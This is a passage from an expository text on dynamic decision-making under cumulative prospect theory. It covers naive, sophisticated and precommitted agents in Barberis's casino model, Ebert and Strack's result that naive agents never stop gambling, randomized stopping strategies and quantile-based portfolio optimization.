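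Some agents may also be unable to stick to a plan. In an example of Hammond's that Lotito discusses, a person would like to take a drug for a while and stop before it does harm, but addiction will change this preference. A naive person becomes an addict, and a sophisticated one never starts. A resolute person would start and then stop as planned, but this is much less plausible for an addict than for someone deciding whether to flip a coin.

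#### The parent and the coin

Machina's example of a parent with one indivisible treat and two children tests these positions. The parent does not mind which child gets the treat, but prefers tossing a fair coin to giving it to either of them outright. This preference violates independence, under which a mixture of two equally good outcomes is as good as either one.

Suppose the coin favours the older child. A parent who ignores that toss faces the original problem again, and so prefers another toss to handing over the treat. A naive parent keeps tossing and never gives the treat away. A sophisticated parent who may toss at most ten times knows that only the tenth toss will count. Without a limit, the sophisticated parent has no last toss from which to reason backwards.

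For Machina's parent, the chance that the younger child had and lost still matters. Tossing again whenever the older child wins would give the younger child a 3/4 chance overall and the older child only 1/4, as Bradley and Stefánsson calculate for a case with the same structure in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. The parent wanted equal chances, and so gives the older child the treat. McClennen's resolute parent does the same because that was the plan.

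Hammond can also accommodate this behaviour, because he allows anything relevant to count as part of a consequence. Receiving the treat after a fair draw then differs from receiving it as a favour, and the parent's preferences no longer violate independence. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this formally satisfies consequentialism, but suspect that it abandons the idea behind the principle. It could also make the principle empty, because if any part of the past can enter the description of an outcome, the two-flip player can count "$50 after abandoning a plan" as worse than "$50", which makes flipping again acceptable.

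It is harder to say which past risks give an agent a good reason to act differently now. The parent has a plausible reason, because the toss gave each child an equal chance and a second toss would undo that. Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend this defence to every violation of independence. They find no lasting benefit in sticking to the earlier plan for people who dislike unknown odds and receive information partway through a problem, and would give up reduction instead.

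The two-flip player seems closer to these people than to the parent. Once the coin has landed heads, the player has gained nothing from the earlier risk of tails that they would lose by keeping the $50. A defender of CPT could reply that the player cares about the overall gamble for its own sake, not only about the money. The 2018 paper *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that if attitudes to uncertain prospects are among a person's ends in this way, bad results in sequential choices cannot show that the person is irrational.

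## Why naive agents keep gambling

The naive player in the two-flip problem abandons its plan once, and then the game ends. In a longer game, a naive agent makes a new plan after every bet, and can decide to keep playing at a point where it had previously planned to leave. How long it stays depends on the bets available, and in some models it plays until it is bankrupt.

### Barberis's casino

In Barberis's casino, a gambler may place up to five fair bets, each winning or losing a fixed amount (here $1), and may leave after any of them. The reference point is the gambler's wealth on arrival, so gains and losses are totals for the whole visit. Barberis chose this reference point because people usually ask a friend back from a casino how much the friend won overall, not how each game went.

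In Barberis's main example, the agent has a value function exponent α of 0.95, a weighting parameter d of 0.5 and loss aversion λ of 1.5. This agent is less loss averse than Tversky and Kahneman's median student and distorts probabilities more strongly. Even so, it turns down a single bet, whose value is w(1/2) · (1 − 1.5) = −0.18. It would also refuse to commit to five bets without the option to leave early, because the total outcome is symmetric around zero and the agent weighs losses more heavily than gains.

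The right to leave changes this. The agent's best plan is to go home if it loses the first bet and otherwise to play until its winnings fall back to zero or the five bets are over. It can then lose at most $1 but can win up to $5, so a series of symmetric bets produces a right-skewed total. The decision weight of the $5 prize is w(1/32) = 0.131, about four times its probability. The gains add 0.87 to the score and the possible $1 loss subtracts 0.53. The total is 0.34, so the agent enters.

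#### What happens inside

An agent who has won four bets can risk the fourth dollar to win a fifth, and the two dollars add almost the same value (0.89 and 0.88). Before the game, a plan to take this fifth bet gives the agent a 1/32 chance of the fifth dollar, which has a weight of 0.131. The plan also cuts the chance of keeping the fourth dollar from 1/16 to 1/32, but this lowers that dollar's weight by only w(1/16) − w(1/32) = 0.037, so the agent plans to bet. After four wins, the chance of the fifth dollar is 1/2 and its weight is 0.354, but betting lowers the fourth dollar's weight by 0.646, so the agent now prefers to leave.

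The conflict is sharper after a loss. An agent that planned to leave after losing its first bet scores −1.5 if it does so. If it bets once more and then leaves, it ends with either 0 or −2, which scores −1.5 · 2^0.95 · w(1/2) = −1.02, so it stays. Another bet is attractive both because the agent underweights an even chance of a larger loss and because its value function is convex for losses. Convexity alone would not cause a reversal, because without probability weighting the agent would have accounted for this preference in its original plan.

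Repeating such comparisons throughout the game shows that the naive agent plays the first three bets whatever happens, then leaves if it is ahead. If it is behind, it continues until it has recovered its losses or the bets run out.

| Final result | Probability under the plan | Probability under actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| +$5 | 1/32 | 0 |
| +$3 | 3/32 | 4/32 |
| +$1 | 2/32 | 12/32 |
| $0 | 10/32 | 6/32 |
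| −$1 | 16/32 | 4/32 |
| −$3 | 0 | 5/32 |
| −$5 | 0 | 1/32 |

The agent plans to play 2.2 bets on average but plays 3.8. Its plan scores 0.34, while its actual behaviour scores −0.71, which is worse than not gambling at all when judged by the agent's own preferences before the first bet.

Because the odds are fair, the agent loses no money on average. When Barberis lowers the chance of winning each bet to 46%, the naive agent loses more on average than the precommitted agent for most parameter values, because it usually gambles longer.

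Hu and colleagues solved the five-bet example again with a different method, which also lets the gambler toss a coin to decide whether to leave. They found the same behaviour except at one point, where their naive gambler leaves with probability 0.18. In the other casinos they studied, with up to 20 bets and various parameters, naive gamblers who entered stopped after gains but never after losses.

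#### Who enters the casino

To see how general this pattern is, Barberis took 20 equally spaced values of each parameter, with α from 0 to 1, d from 0.3 to 1 and λ from 1 to 4. For each of the resulting 8,000 combinations, he enumerated every plan for the five bets.

The naive agent enters for 1,813 combinations. In 1,021 of these, it has a loss-exit plan, meaning it plans to leave sooner if it is losing than if it is winning, but it then does roughly the opposite. In the other 792, it plans to leave early with a gain and play longer after losses, and it roughly follows that plan. These cases mostly have a low α, a low λ or a high d, so a large loss is not much worse than a small one, or its small probability gets little extra weight.

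The counts are of parameter combinations on a grid rather than people, and many of those combinations are far from any estimate for real people. At the 1992 median estimates (α = 0.88, d = 0.65, λ = 2.25), the agent does not enter, because the plan described above scores −0.27 and no other plan for five bets scores above zero.

More bets allow a more skewed distribution of total winnings. Barberis derives a condition under which a plan of the same form scores above zero, which holds at the median parameters if the casino offers at least 26 bets. Hu and colleagues report that this minimum falls to 20 with Tversky and Kahneman's separate weighting parameters for gains and losses. So the explanation can apply to a typical person only if they expect a fairly long session.

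The precommitted agent enters for the same 1,813 combinations as the naive agent, since both solve the same problem when deciding whether to enter. To keep to its plan, it can limit the cash it brings, which helps it resist the temptation to chase losses. The temptation to leave early with a gain is weaker, and the casino has an interest in helping the agent resist it. Barberis suggests that this may be why some casinos give winning customers vouchers for free meals and rooms.

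The sophisticated agent without such devices enters for only 753 combinations, all far from the median estimates. A casino with two bets shows why. The attractive plan is to leave after a loss and play on after a win, which scores

2^α · w(1/2 · 1/2) − λ · w(1/2).

But 2^α · w(1/2) is below 1 whenever α and d are between 0 and 1. After a win, the agent therefore prefers a sure $1 to an even chance of $2. After a loss, it prefers an even chance of losing $2 to a sure loss of $1. The sophisticated agent knows this, so it evaluates what it will really do:

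w(1/2) − λ · 2^α · w(1/4).

The large, overweighted outcome is now a loss, and loss aversion magnifies it. With the parameters of Barberis's main example, the attractive plan has a value of −0.01 and the actual behaviour a value of −0.42. With a third bet, the naive agent's best plan has a positive value, so the agent enters the casino. Barberis suggests that most Americans may not gamble in casinos partly because they foresee that they would depart from their plan.

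Barberis also considers a casino with no closing time, in which the gambler has a 45% chance of winning each bet and must leave once their losses reach 100 times the stake. With the same preferences as before, the naive agent plans to leave when it is seven bets ahead or one bet behind. When it is behind, however, it actually leaves only at the loss limit.

### A skewed plan at every moment

The naive agent in the five-bet casino stops when it is ahead, but Ebert and Strack (2015) prove in *Until the Bitter End* that with a richer choice of bets it never stops, whether it is winning or losing. They start with a single small bet and then show how a stopping plan can reproduce that bet at any moment.

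#### The small bet

Consider a bet that wins (1 − p)ε with probability p and loses pε otherwise. It is fair for any p, and if p is small it offers a small chance of a relatively large gain. Suppose the agent is at its reference point and ε is tiny. If the value function has a finite slope on each side, it is nearly straight over such small amounts, but λ times steeper for losses. The bet's score is then approximately proportional to

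w₊(p) · (1 − p) − λ · w₋(1 − p) · p

where w₊ and w₋ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. The agent accepts if

w₊(p)/p > λ · w₋(1 − p)/(1 − p).

In other words, the agent must overweight the win, relative to the loss, by a factor greater than λ. Ebert and Strack assume that at least one probability p satisfies two inequalities:

w₊(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp)

w₋(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp)

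They describe this condition as probability weighting that is stronger than loss aversion. Dividing the first inequality by p and the second by 1 − p gives the requirement for accepting the bet.

The same condition applies when the agent is already ahead or behind. If both outcomes of the bet are gains, the kink at the reference point does not matter, and where the value function is smooth the agent only has to overweight p. If both are losses, it only has to underweight 1 − p. The two inequalities guarantee both of these. The agent therefore finds some arbitrarily small fair bet attractive at every level of wealth. Ebert and Strack call this "skewness preference in the small".

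As an example, take p = 0.05, d = 0.65 and λ = 2.25, with straight value functions on both sides of the reference point. The bet wins 19 cents with probability 1/20 and otherwise loses 1 cent. Since w(0.05) = 0.122 and w(0.95) = 0.824, it scores

0.122 · 19 − 2.25 · 0.824 · 1 = 0.46.

The agent accepts, and would still accept if the prize were 17 cents, although it would then lose a tenth of a cent on average. The win does not have to be extremely unlikely, since Ebert and Strack find that p can be as high as 7.2% for Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and λ = 2.25.

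The theorem's assumptions exclude Tversky and Kahneman's own value function, a power function, because its slope is infinite at the reference point. Ebert and Strack analyze it separately and obtain similar results.

#### From the bet to a plan

Now suppose the agent holds an asset whose price follows a diffusion, a random path without jumps. Financial models often describe share prices this way. The agent can sell at any time and has no deadline.

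The agent considers selling if the price falls by 1 cent or rises by 19 cents, whichever happens first. If the price has no trend, the expected change under this plan is zero, so the probability of reaching the upper target first is 1/20, since 1/20 · 19 − 19/20 · 1 = 0. By setting a stop-loss just below the current price and a target further above it, the agent turns a symmetric price movement into the skewed bet above. It values this plan more than selling now, so it holds on.

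When the price has fallen by 1 cent, the plan requires the agent to sell. But a naive agent reconsiders at the new price and can again set a stop-loss 1 cent lower and a target 19 cents higher. (The best distances may change with the agent's wealth, but the first part of the argument guarantees that suitable ones exist.) The agent prefers this new plan to selling, so it waits again. The same happens if the price reaches the upper target. Because such a plan is always available, the agent never sells.

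A downward trend does not stop the agent from gambling, however steep it is. Suppose the price falls by $1 an hour on average, and its hourly change has a standard deviation of $1. The chance of rising by $19 before falling by $1 is practically zero. But the chance of rising by 19 cents before falling by 1 cent is 4.1%, and with distances one tenth as large it is 4.9%, close to the 5% of a fair process. Over short enough distances, random movement outweighs the trend, so the agent can always find a plan that is nearly fair. It accepts a small expected loss each time, without counting the losses from the plans it will make later.

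Ebert and Strack's theorem holds for any reference point, including one that moves over time, as long as the agent treats it as fixed when deciding. A taste for risk alone would not produce the same behaviour. Ebert and Strack show that an expected-utility agent with a power or exponential utility function, even a strongly risk-loving one, stops gambling on processes with a steep enough downward trend and little random movement.

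#### Bankruptcy and the unused option

In a casino where wealth follows a diffusion with a constant downward trend, the naive agent gambles until it has nothing left, which happens with probability 1.

Ebert and Strack's other example is an American option, which its holder may exercise at any time to receive the current price X minus a fixed cost K. Suppose X is above K and tends to fall. The agent could exercise immediately and collect X − K, but at every moment it finds a plan for exercising later that it values more, so it never exercises and receives nothing.

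The theorem also conflicts with a common explanation of how people trade shares. Many investors are quicker to sell shares that have risen than shares that have fallen, a pattern called the disposition effect. A naive agent in Barberis's casino model behaves similarly, and Barberis suggests that the model could account for the effect. Ebert and Strack's agent sells neither kind of share, so it cannot show the effect.

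### Which premise fails?

Ebert and Strack regard these predictions as unrealistic for actual investors and treat the theorem as a warning about combining probability weighting with naivety. If people do stop gambling, at least one of the theorem's premises must not hold for them.

#### Naivety

A precommitted agent would follow its first plan and stop at the first threshold it reaches. A sophisticated agent would foresee abandoning its stop-loss, and under similar conditions it may never start gambling. The theorem therefore depends on an agent that repeats the same mistake indefinitely without learning from it.

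Barberis distinguishes two forms of naivety. Some people do not realize that they will be tempted to change their plan, though several visits to a casino may teach them this. Others expect the temptation but wrongly believe they will resist it. He thinks the second mistake can last much longer, since people often remain confident of their future self-control after repeated failures. Neither form makes it likely that someone would break the same stop-loss thousands of times in one day, as the diffusion model requires.

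*Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that even a fully naive agent in Ebert and Strack's model may voluntarily stop gambling if it can use randomized plans, in which its decisions depend on chance.

#### Strong probability weighting

The argument fails without probability weighting. Without weighting, a loss-averse agent at its reference point refuses every sufficiently small fair bet if the value function has finite slopes, as the theorem assumes. Loss-averse agents can still accept some fair gambles, because convexity for losses makes a small chance of a large loss easier to tolerate. For example, with α = 0.5, λ = 1.2 and no weighting, the naive agent enters Barberis's five-bet casino, planning to leave early with a gain. Ebert and Strack point out that models with a loss-averse, S-shaped value function but no weighting have explained individual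 trading behaviour.

The condition is easy to meet for agents that do weight probabilities. It holds if the slopes of w₊ at 0 and w₋ at 1 both exceed λ. For Tversky and Kahneman's function with d below 1, these slopes are infinite, so a small enough p satisfies the condition for any finite loss aversion.

At λ = 2.25, the argument does not have to rely on the extreme ends of the weighting function, because winning probabilities from 5% to 7.2% satisfy Ebert and Strack's condition and the function fits well between 0.05 and 0.95. But the margin is narrow. With d = 0.65, the condition holds at p = 0.05 only if λ is below about 2.6. For a more loss-averse agent, the argument has to rely on winning probabilities below 5%, about which the original experiment provides little guidance.

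#### Small skewed bets

The five-bet casino and the diffusion model give different results mainly because they differ in which gambles are still available near the end. A single even-money bet has no skewness, so Barberis's gambler has to combine several bets to create it. With only one bet left, the gambler can't do this and leaves if ahead.

Ebert and Strack change only the probability of winning each bet in this casino, from 1/2 to 1/37, the chance of winning a single-number bet in French roulette. This makes every bet skewed, including the last one. They find that an agent with the 1992 parameters never stops gambling, however many rounds there are.

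At the standard roulette payout of 35 times the stake, a small change in the estimated weighting parameters can determine whether a single spin is attractive. With the separate parameters for gains and losses, a $1 bet scores 0.16 at the reference point, so the agent accepts it despite an expected loss of 2.7 cents. With the average parameter, 0.65, for both, the bet scores −0.02 and the agent refuses. However, an agent with several spins ahead could also combine them into other plans.

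Ebert and Strack say that whether real settings offer suitable bets is an empirical question. Their argument applies easily to a liquid market in which an investor can trade at any moment or buy securities with almost any payoff. It applies less well to large, indivisible investments, assets whose prices jump, or blackjack at $10,000 a hand, because the agent cannot place a stop-loss just below its current wealth.

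Small stakes are not always necessary. *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2019) studies a casino with fair $1 bets and no closing time. The smallest possible loss is $1, but the gambler can set its target as high as it likes. At the 1992 median estimates, a plan to leave after losing $1 or winning $99 scores 0.58, and raising the target to $9,999 increases the score to 6.0. For a large target a, the value grows like a^α and the decision weight shrinks like a^(−d), so the score has no upper limit when α is greater than d, as in most published estimates.

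The same calculation works from any level of gains or losses, so a naive gambler who does not use coin tosses to decide when to stop plays forever. This version of the result requires unlimited time instead of tiny bets. If the casino has a closing time, gamblers cannot reach distant targets, which is why the naive gamblers in the models of Barberis and of Hu and colleagues still stop when they are ahead.

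## When randomized and history-dependent policies do better

The naive gamblers who never leave can only stop or continue at each moment. A gambler could also toss a coin and leave on heads, or base the decision on how they reached their current winnings. Neither helps an agent that maximizes expected utility, but under CPT either can raise the CPT value of the best plan.

### Why a coin toss can help

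Suppose an agent continues with probability θ and otherwise stops. Its expected utility is

θ · (expected utility of continuing) + (1 − θ) · (utility of stopping)

If the score of a mixture of two options is an average of their scores, it cannot exceed the higher score, so the agent does at least as well by taking the better option outright. Tse (2016), in a doctoral thesis on prospect theory, points out that this argument fails under probability weighting, because the mixture's score is generally not such an average.

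For example, take a player with linear values and d = 0.65 who can have a sure $18 or a 10% chance of $100.

| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $18 | 18 | 18.0 |
| 10% chance of $100 | 100 · w(0.10) | 17.9 |
| Fair coin between the two | 18 · w(0.55) + 82 · w(0.05) | 18.4 |

With the coin, the player has a 5% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $18 and a 45% chance of nothing. The player therefore gets at least $18 with probability 0.55 and a further $82 with probability 0.05. Compared with the gamble alone, the coin raises the chance of getting at least $18 from 10% to 55%. It halves the chance of $100 but reduces its weight by only a third, from 0.179 to 0.122, because w is steep near zero. A biased coin that selects the gamble 70% of the time scores slightly higher, at 18.6.

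A valuation V is called quasi-convex if a mixture never scores higher than the better of its parts:

V(pF + (1 − p)G) ≤ max{V(F), V(G)}

for all distributions F and G and every p between 0 and 1. Expected utility has this property and CPT does not. This means that some mixtures help, not that all of them do. In the two-flip problem with prizes of $50 and $100, the plan to flip again for certain still scores highest before the first flip, and any chance of keeping the $50 lowers its score of 29.3.

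### After the coin has landed

The player with the $18 would not want to accept the result of the toss. If the coin selects the gamble, which is worth 17.9, the player would prefer the sure $18, worth 18, and would like another toss, worth 18.4, even more. If the coin selects the $18, another toss is still worth more. A naive player with no limit on tosses therefore keeps tossing and never collects anything, like the naive parent in Machina's example.

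If only one toss is possible, the player takes the $18 however the coin lands. A sophisticated player foresees this and places no value on the coin. Allowing ten tosses makes no difference, because the last toss is useless and, working backwards, the others are too. To obtain the 18.4, the player must commit to the coin's result in advance, for instance by buying a single ticket with a 5% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $18.

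### Stochastic policies in Markov decision processes

Lepel and Barakat use a similar choice to prove that the best CPT policy in an MDP may have to be stochastic, meaning it assigns probabilities to actions instead of picking one. Action A pays 1. Action B pays 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. The value function is linear, and the weighting function again gives the best 10% of outcomes half the total weight.

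Always choosing A scores 1, always choosing B scores 1.08, and choosing B with probability 0.2 scores 1.19. The randomized policy gives the agent exactly a 10% chance of receiving 1.5, which is enough to cover the heavily weighted part of the distribution. Choosing B more often would mainly increase the risk of ending with nothing. The rewards in this example are random, but Lepel and Barakat note that moving the randomness into the transitions between states gives the same result with fixed rewards.

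Randomizing can help because of the probability weighting, not the value function. Without weighting, a deterministic policy that keeps track of accumulated reward is enough, whatever the shape of the value function. Lepel and Barakat leave open whether any weighting functions other than the identity always allow a deterministic optimum. The integral formula for CPT shows that some do. Mixing two policies averages the probabilities inside w₊ and w₋, so if w₊ is convex and w₋ is concave, as with w₊(p) = p² and w₋(p) = √p, the mixture scores no more than the average of the two policies' scores. Any stochastic policy in a finite problem is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic policies, so at least one of them scores as well as the stochastic policy or better.

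An agent with such weights is pessimistic, giving too little weight to its best outcomes and too much to its worst. Tversky and Kahneman's function is concave at small probabilities and convex at large ones, for both gains and losses, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Histories in place of coins

In his casino model, Barberis considered only Markovian strategies, in which the decision to leave depends only on the round and the current winnings. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* (2016) shows that a precommitted gambler can do strictly better by also using the betting history, or by tossing coins, and attributes the improvement to the failure of quasi-convexity.

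A gambler can use the order of past wins and losses to randomize. A gambler who is $1 ahead after three bets has won twice and lost once, and the loss is equally likely to have come first, second or third. If the gambler always plays the first three bets, leaving at this point only when the loss came last gives the same distribution of final winnings as leaving with probability 1/3 regardless of the order. Any history-dependent strategy can be replaced by an equivalent randomized Markovian one in this way, using the same averaging over histories that Lepel and Barakat use for MDPs.

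History-dependent strategies cannot reproduce every randomized strategy, because histories provide only certain probabilities. In this case, the gambler can use them to leave with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but not 0.04. Before the first bet, there is no history to use. Randomized strategies are therefore at least as good as history-dependent ones, which are at least as good as plain Markovian ones.

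Both inequalities can be strict, but the differences may be tiny. *Casino gambling problem under probability weighting* (Hu, 2016) gives an example with six bets, α = 0.9, d = 0.4 and λ = 2.25. The best Markovian strategy scores 0.250440, the best history-dependent strategy 0.250693 and a randomized strategy 0.250702, a total improvement of about 0.1%. In Barberis's five-bet example, Hu and colleagues find that the precommitted gambler should leave with probability 0.009 after four straight wins and with probability 0.037 when $2 ahead after four bets. This raises the score only from 0.33694 to 0.33696.

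A coin can matter more to whether the gambler enters. With two bets and no coin, the chances of winning or losing any given amount are multiples of 1/4, so the steepest part of the weighting function plays no role. Tse gives an example with α = 0.5, d = 0.5 and λ = 1.15 in which every plan that involves entering scores below zero if the gambler has no coin. With a coin, the gambler enters with probability 0.47, leaves after a loss, and bets again after a win with probability 0.45. This plan scores about 0.005, so the gambler barely prefers it to staying away.

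Hu and colleagues also show that letting a gambler toss a biased coin to decide whether to enter a casino can lead him to enter even if it offers only one bet. Entering with probability q gives him a q/2 chance of winning $1 and the same chance of losing $1. If gains and losses have the same weighting function, loss aversion makes this unattractive for every q. With Tversky and Kahneman's separate parameters for gains and losses, it is attractive only when q is below about 1 in 13,000. The result therefore depends on the shape of the weighting function at probabilities far smaller than any in the original experiment.

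### A single toss at the start

A precommitted gambler can draw all the random numbers before starting, instead of tossing a coin at each decision. For some stopping problems, this leads to a simple plan. *Optimal Stopping and the Sufficiency of Randomized Threshold Strategies* (Henderson, Hobson and Zeng, 2018) considers threshold rules, under which an agent stops when a price first leaves a chosen interval. Under a randomized threshold rule, the agent draws the interval at random at the start and then keeps to it.

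They prove that for every stopping rule there is a randomized threshold rule with the same score, on three conditions:

- the price follows a diffusion whose movements depend only on its current level;
- the score depends only on the distribution of the price at which the agent stops;
- the agent has a source of randomness that is independent of the price.

The second condition excludes discounting, because with discounting the time of stopping would also matter. If the valuation is also quasi-convex and satisfies a continuity condition, the agent does not need the random draw. CPT satisfies the second condition but is not quasi-convex, so the agent may need the draw.

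The proof shows that suitable random intervals can reproduce any distribution of final prices that a stopping rule can achieve. Suppose a price without a trend starts at zero, and the agent wants to stop at −10, 0 and 10 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The agent can toss a fair coin, stop immediately on heads, and on tails wait until the price reaches −10 or 10.

The agent could also produce this distribution without a coin. It waits until the price reaches −5 or 5, then stops the next time the price is at −10, 0 or 10. This rule depends on history because the agent continues at zero before the price has reached −5 or 5 but stops there afterwards. A continuous price path is random enough to replace the coin, unlike the path in the casino.

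An observer therefore cannot infer much from seeing an agent stop only at new highs or lows. Henderson and colleagues point out that an expected-utility maximizer can behave this way, but so can an agent that has a different valuation and draws its thresholds at random.

### Can a coin make a naive gambler stop?

A precommitted agent scores the same under equivalent rules, but the choice between them can completely change what a naive agent does, because a naive agent carries out only the first moment of each plan. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* uses this to challenge Ebert and Strack's conclusion that a naive agent never stops.

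Ebert and Strack infer that the agent continues from the fact that some plan always scores higher than stopping. The inference is valid if the agent must choose to stop or continue without randomizing. But if the agent can flip a coin to decide, the best plan may include some chance of stopping immediately.

In the earlier example, a price rises by 19 cents with probability 1/20 and otherwise falls by 1 cent. With λ = 2.25 and d = 0.65, the plan to wait for one of these outcomes scores 0.46. If the agent instead stops immediately with probability 1/4 and otherwise follows the plan, the score rises to 0.67, because the weight of the win falls only from 0.122 to 0.103 while the weight of the loss falls from 0.82 to 0.57.

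Tse proves that such a mixture is better for an agent at its reference point if w₋ is steeper at 1 − p than w₊ is at p, where p is the probability of winning. Tse keeps Ebert and Strack's assumptions and adds that the value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, and that a loss always outweighs an equal gain. With d = 0.65, the slope condition holds for every p below 1/2. With the separate parameters for gains and losses, it holds for p between 0.0023 and 1/2.

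#### From a better plan to the best plan

This is not yet enough to make the agent stop, because some other plan that never involves stopping immediately could score even higher. Tse therefore works out the best distribution of final wealth in two examples. In one, the price has no trend and the agent starts at its reference point. Values are linear apart from loss aversion, but gains above a cap add nothing, as if the casino asked big winners to leave. With a cap of $100, λ = 2.25 and d = 0.65, the best distribution is approximately:

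- a gain of $100 with probability 2.9%;
- a loss of $3.80 with probability 76.5%;
- no gain or loss with probability 20.6%.

An agent can achieve the last of these by stopping at the start, but Tse describes several other rules that produce the same distribution and shows that a naive agent behaves differently under each. If it uses a history-dependent rule without a coin, it always begins by continuing, and so never stops. If it tosses a coin whenever it is at the reference point, it stops almost immediately, because a diffusion returns to its starting point infinitely often in any period, however short. If it stops at a steady random rate while at the reference point, it may gamble for some time before stopping.

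Tse favours this last rule because it treats every return to the same wealth alike, regardless of the past. That requirement is reasonable, but it is an assumption added to CPT and naivety, which alone do not determine whether the agent stops.

The agent also has to follow the result of the coin toss. Tse assumes that it can commit itself at the present moment but not at later ones. Without this ability, it could reject the result and toss again, as the player with the $18 would. There is some evidence that people leave choices to chance. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people who faced the same question three times in a row often changed their answers, and many were willing to pay for a coin flip to settle the choice. But Hu and colleagues add that people may randomize for reasons unrelated to CPT, such as avoiding responsibility or regret.

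#### Stopping when ahead

With Tversky and Kahneman's power value function, which is infinitely steep at the reference point, the best distribution never includes the reference point. Tse studies an agent with this function, using exponents of 0.5 for gains and 0.9 for losses, λ = 1.25 and d = 0.7. The asset's price has no trend, and its reference value is 1. A naive agent that follows the steady-rate rule may sell at any price above 1.015, but never below it.

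The analysis requires a best plan to exist, but none does at the 1992 median estimates because the score has no upper limit, as in the casino with no closing time. The example therefore shows that coins can make some naive CPT agents stop, but not that they would make the median student in the original experiment stop.

Coins have a similarly one-sided effect in a casino with fixed $1 bets and no closing time. In an example from Hu, with exponents of 0.5 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a naive gambler who is $4 behind plans to leave at a loss of $5 with probability 97.1%, and otherwise with a gain. Once $5 behind, the gambler plans instead to leave at a loss of $6 with probability 97.7%. Neither plan includes any chance of leaving immediately, so the gambler continues. When the gambler is $1 ahead, by contrast, the best plan includes some chance of leaving with that dollar.

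## Computing the best plan under commitment

A precommitted agent has to solve only the problem it faces at the start. The Bellman recursion cannot solve it, and trying every plan works only for very small problems. Researchers in mathematical finance found another method. A plan's CPT score depends only on the distribution of its final outcomes, so they first look for the best distribution that any plan can produce, and then for a plan that produces it.

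The two-flip problem with prizes of $50 and $100 shows the idea. Let θ be the probability that the player flips again after heads. The player then wins $100 with probability θ/4 and $50 with probability (1 − θ)/2, so there is one attainable distribution for each θ between 0 and 1. The score is

50 · [ w(1/2 − θ/4) + w(θ/4) ]

which rises from 21.9 at θ = 0 to 29.3 at θ = 1. This calculation finds the best plan without ever asking what the player would prefer at the second coin.

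In larger problems, most of the work is describing which distributions are attainable. Prices determine this for an investor, odds for a gambler, and transition probabilities in an MDP.

### Portfolios and the quantile formulation

Jin and Zhou solved the CPT investor's problem in *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time* (2008), and He and Zhou extended the approach to many other objectives in *Portfolio Choice via Quantiles* (2011). The simplest case is a complete market, in which an investor can buy any payoff that depends on how prices move. The pricing kernel ξ is today's price of $1 paid in a particular state of the world, divided by that state's probability. A payoff X therefore costs E[ξX].

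Suppose for now that every outcome counts as a gain. The method starts by describing the payoff through its quantile function Q(p), the amount that the payoff stays at or below with probability p. Q(0.5), for example, is the median. A thin slice of outcomes at position p, with probability dp, has a probability of about 1 − p of being beaten. Its decision weight is w(1 − p + dp) − w(1 − p), or w′(1 − p) dp, so the score is

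CPT(X) = ∫ v(Q(p)) · w′(1 − p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

The weights now belong to fixed ranks and do not change when the investor changes Q. If v is concave, the score is concave in Q, so standard optimization methods work again.

The budget also has to be expressed through Q. Many payoffs share the same distribution but have different prices. The cheapest one pays the largest amounts in the cheapest states, and it costs

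∫ Q(p) · Q_ξ(1 − p) dp

where Q_ξ is the quantile function of the pricing kernel. Paying more for the same distribution would waste money, so a distribution is attainable if this cost is within the investor's initial wealth.

With a multiplier μ for the budget, the investor can now choose Q(p) separately at each p by maximizing v(Q(p)) · w′(1 − p) − μ · Q(p) · Q_ξ(1 − p). The solution satisfies

v′(Q(p)) = μ · Q_ξ(1 − p) / w′(1 − p)

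and μ takes the value at which the investor spends exactly its wealth.

A quantile function cannot fall as p rises, so this formula is valid only if the ratio on the right never rises with p. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function breaks this condition in standard models of share prices, because its slope becomes infinite at a probability of 1 and the very worst outcomes get too much weight. The best Q is then flat over a range of p, so the investor receives the same amount in a range of bad states.

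#### A two-period example

Suppose a share costs $100 and, in each of two periods, rises by 30% or falls by 20% with equal probability. The interest rate is zero. A claim that pays $1 after a rise costs $0.40, and a claim that pays $1 after a fall costs $0.60, since 0.4 · 130 + 0.6 · 80 = 100. The investor has $100, a reference point of zero, the value function √x and d = 0.65.

| Share price moves | Price of $1 | Decision weight | Best payoff | Best payoff without weighting |
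|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 0.16 | 0.293 | $297 | $225 |
| Up, down | 0.24 | 0.145 | $62.50 | $100 |
| Down, up | 0.24 | 0.160 | $62.50 | $100 |
| Down, down | 0.36 | 0.401 | $62.50 | $44 |

For √x, the pointwise formula makes each payoff proportional to the square of the ratio of its weight to its price. Applied to each row separately, the formula would pay more after two falls than after one, which contradicts the ranking used to compute the weights. The solution therefore pools the last three rows. The investor gets a guaranteed minimum and a lottery-like chance of a larger payoff.

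One finds the trades by working backwards, calculating how many shares turn the wealth needed today into the wealth needed after each possible price move. The investor borrows $87 and buys $187 of shares. If the price falls, it sells everything and is left with $62.50. If the price rises, it increases its shareholding to $469. This resembles the plan of Barberis's gambler, who intends to leave after a loss and play on after a win. An investor without probability weighting would keep 1.67 times its wealth in shares throughout.

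#### Gains and losses together

When some outcomes are losses, the value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, and the two sides may have different weighting functions. Jin and Zhou therefore split the problem in two. They fix the probability of ending with a gain and the amount of money the investor spends on gains. They then find the best gains for that amount and, separately, the losses that reduce the plan's value least while raising whatever money the gains require beyond the investor's own. They show that the gains belong in the cheapest states, which leaves only a search over the probability and the amount.

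In the loss problem, unlike the gain problem, the best plan has a single size of loss, because the value function is convex for losses and this makes spreading them over many sizes unattractive. The investor bets on good states of the market and accepts a fixed, known loss in the bad ones.

#### Ill-posed problems

A problem is ill-posed if its score has no upper limit, so that no plan is best. The casino with fair bets and no closing time is ill-posed at the median estimates, and so is the problem of an investor who can buy lottery tickets at their expected value. With α = 0.88 and d = 0.65, keeping $100 scores 57.5, while spending it on a one-in-a-billion chance of $100 billion scores 6,760. In a complete market with a continuous pricing kernel, investors can buy such tickets at this price or less.

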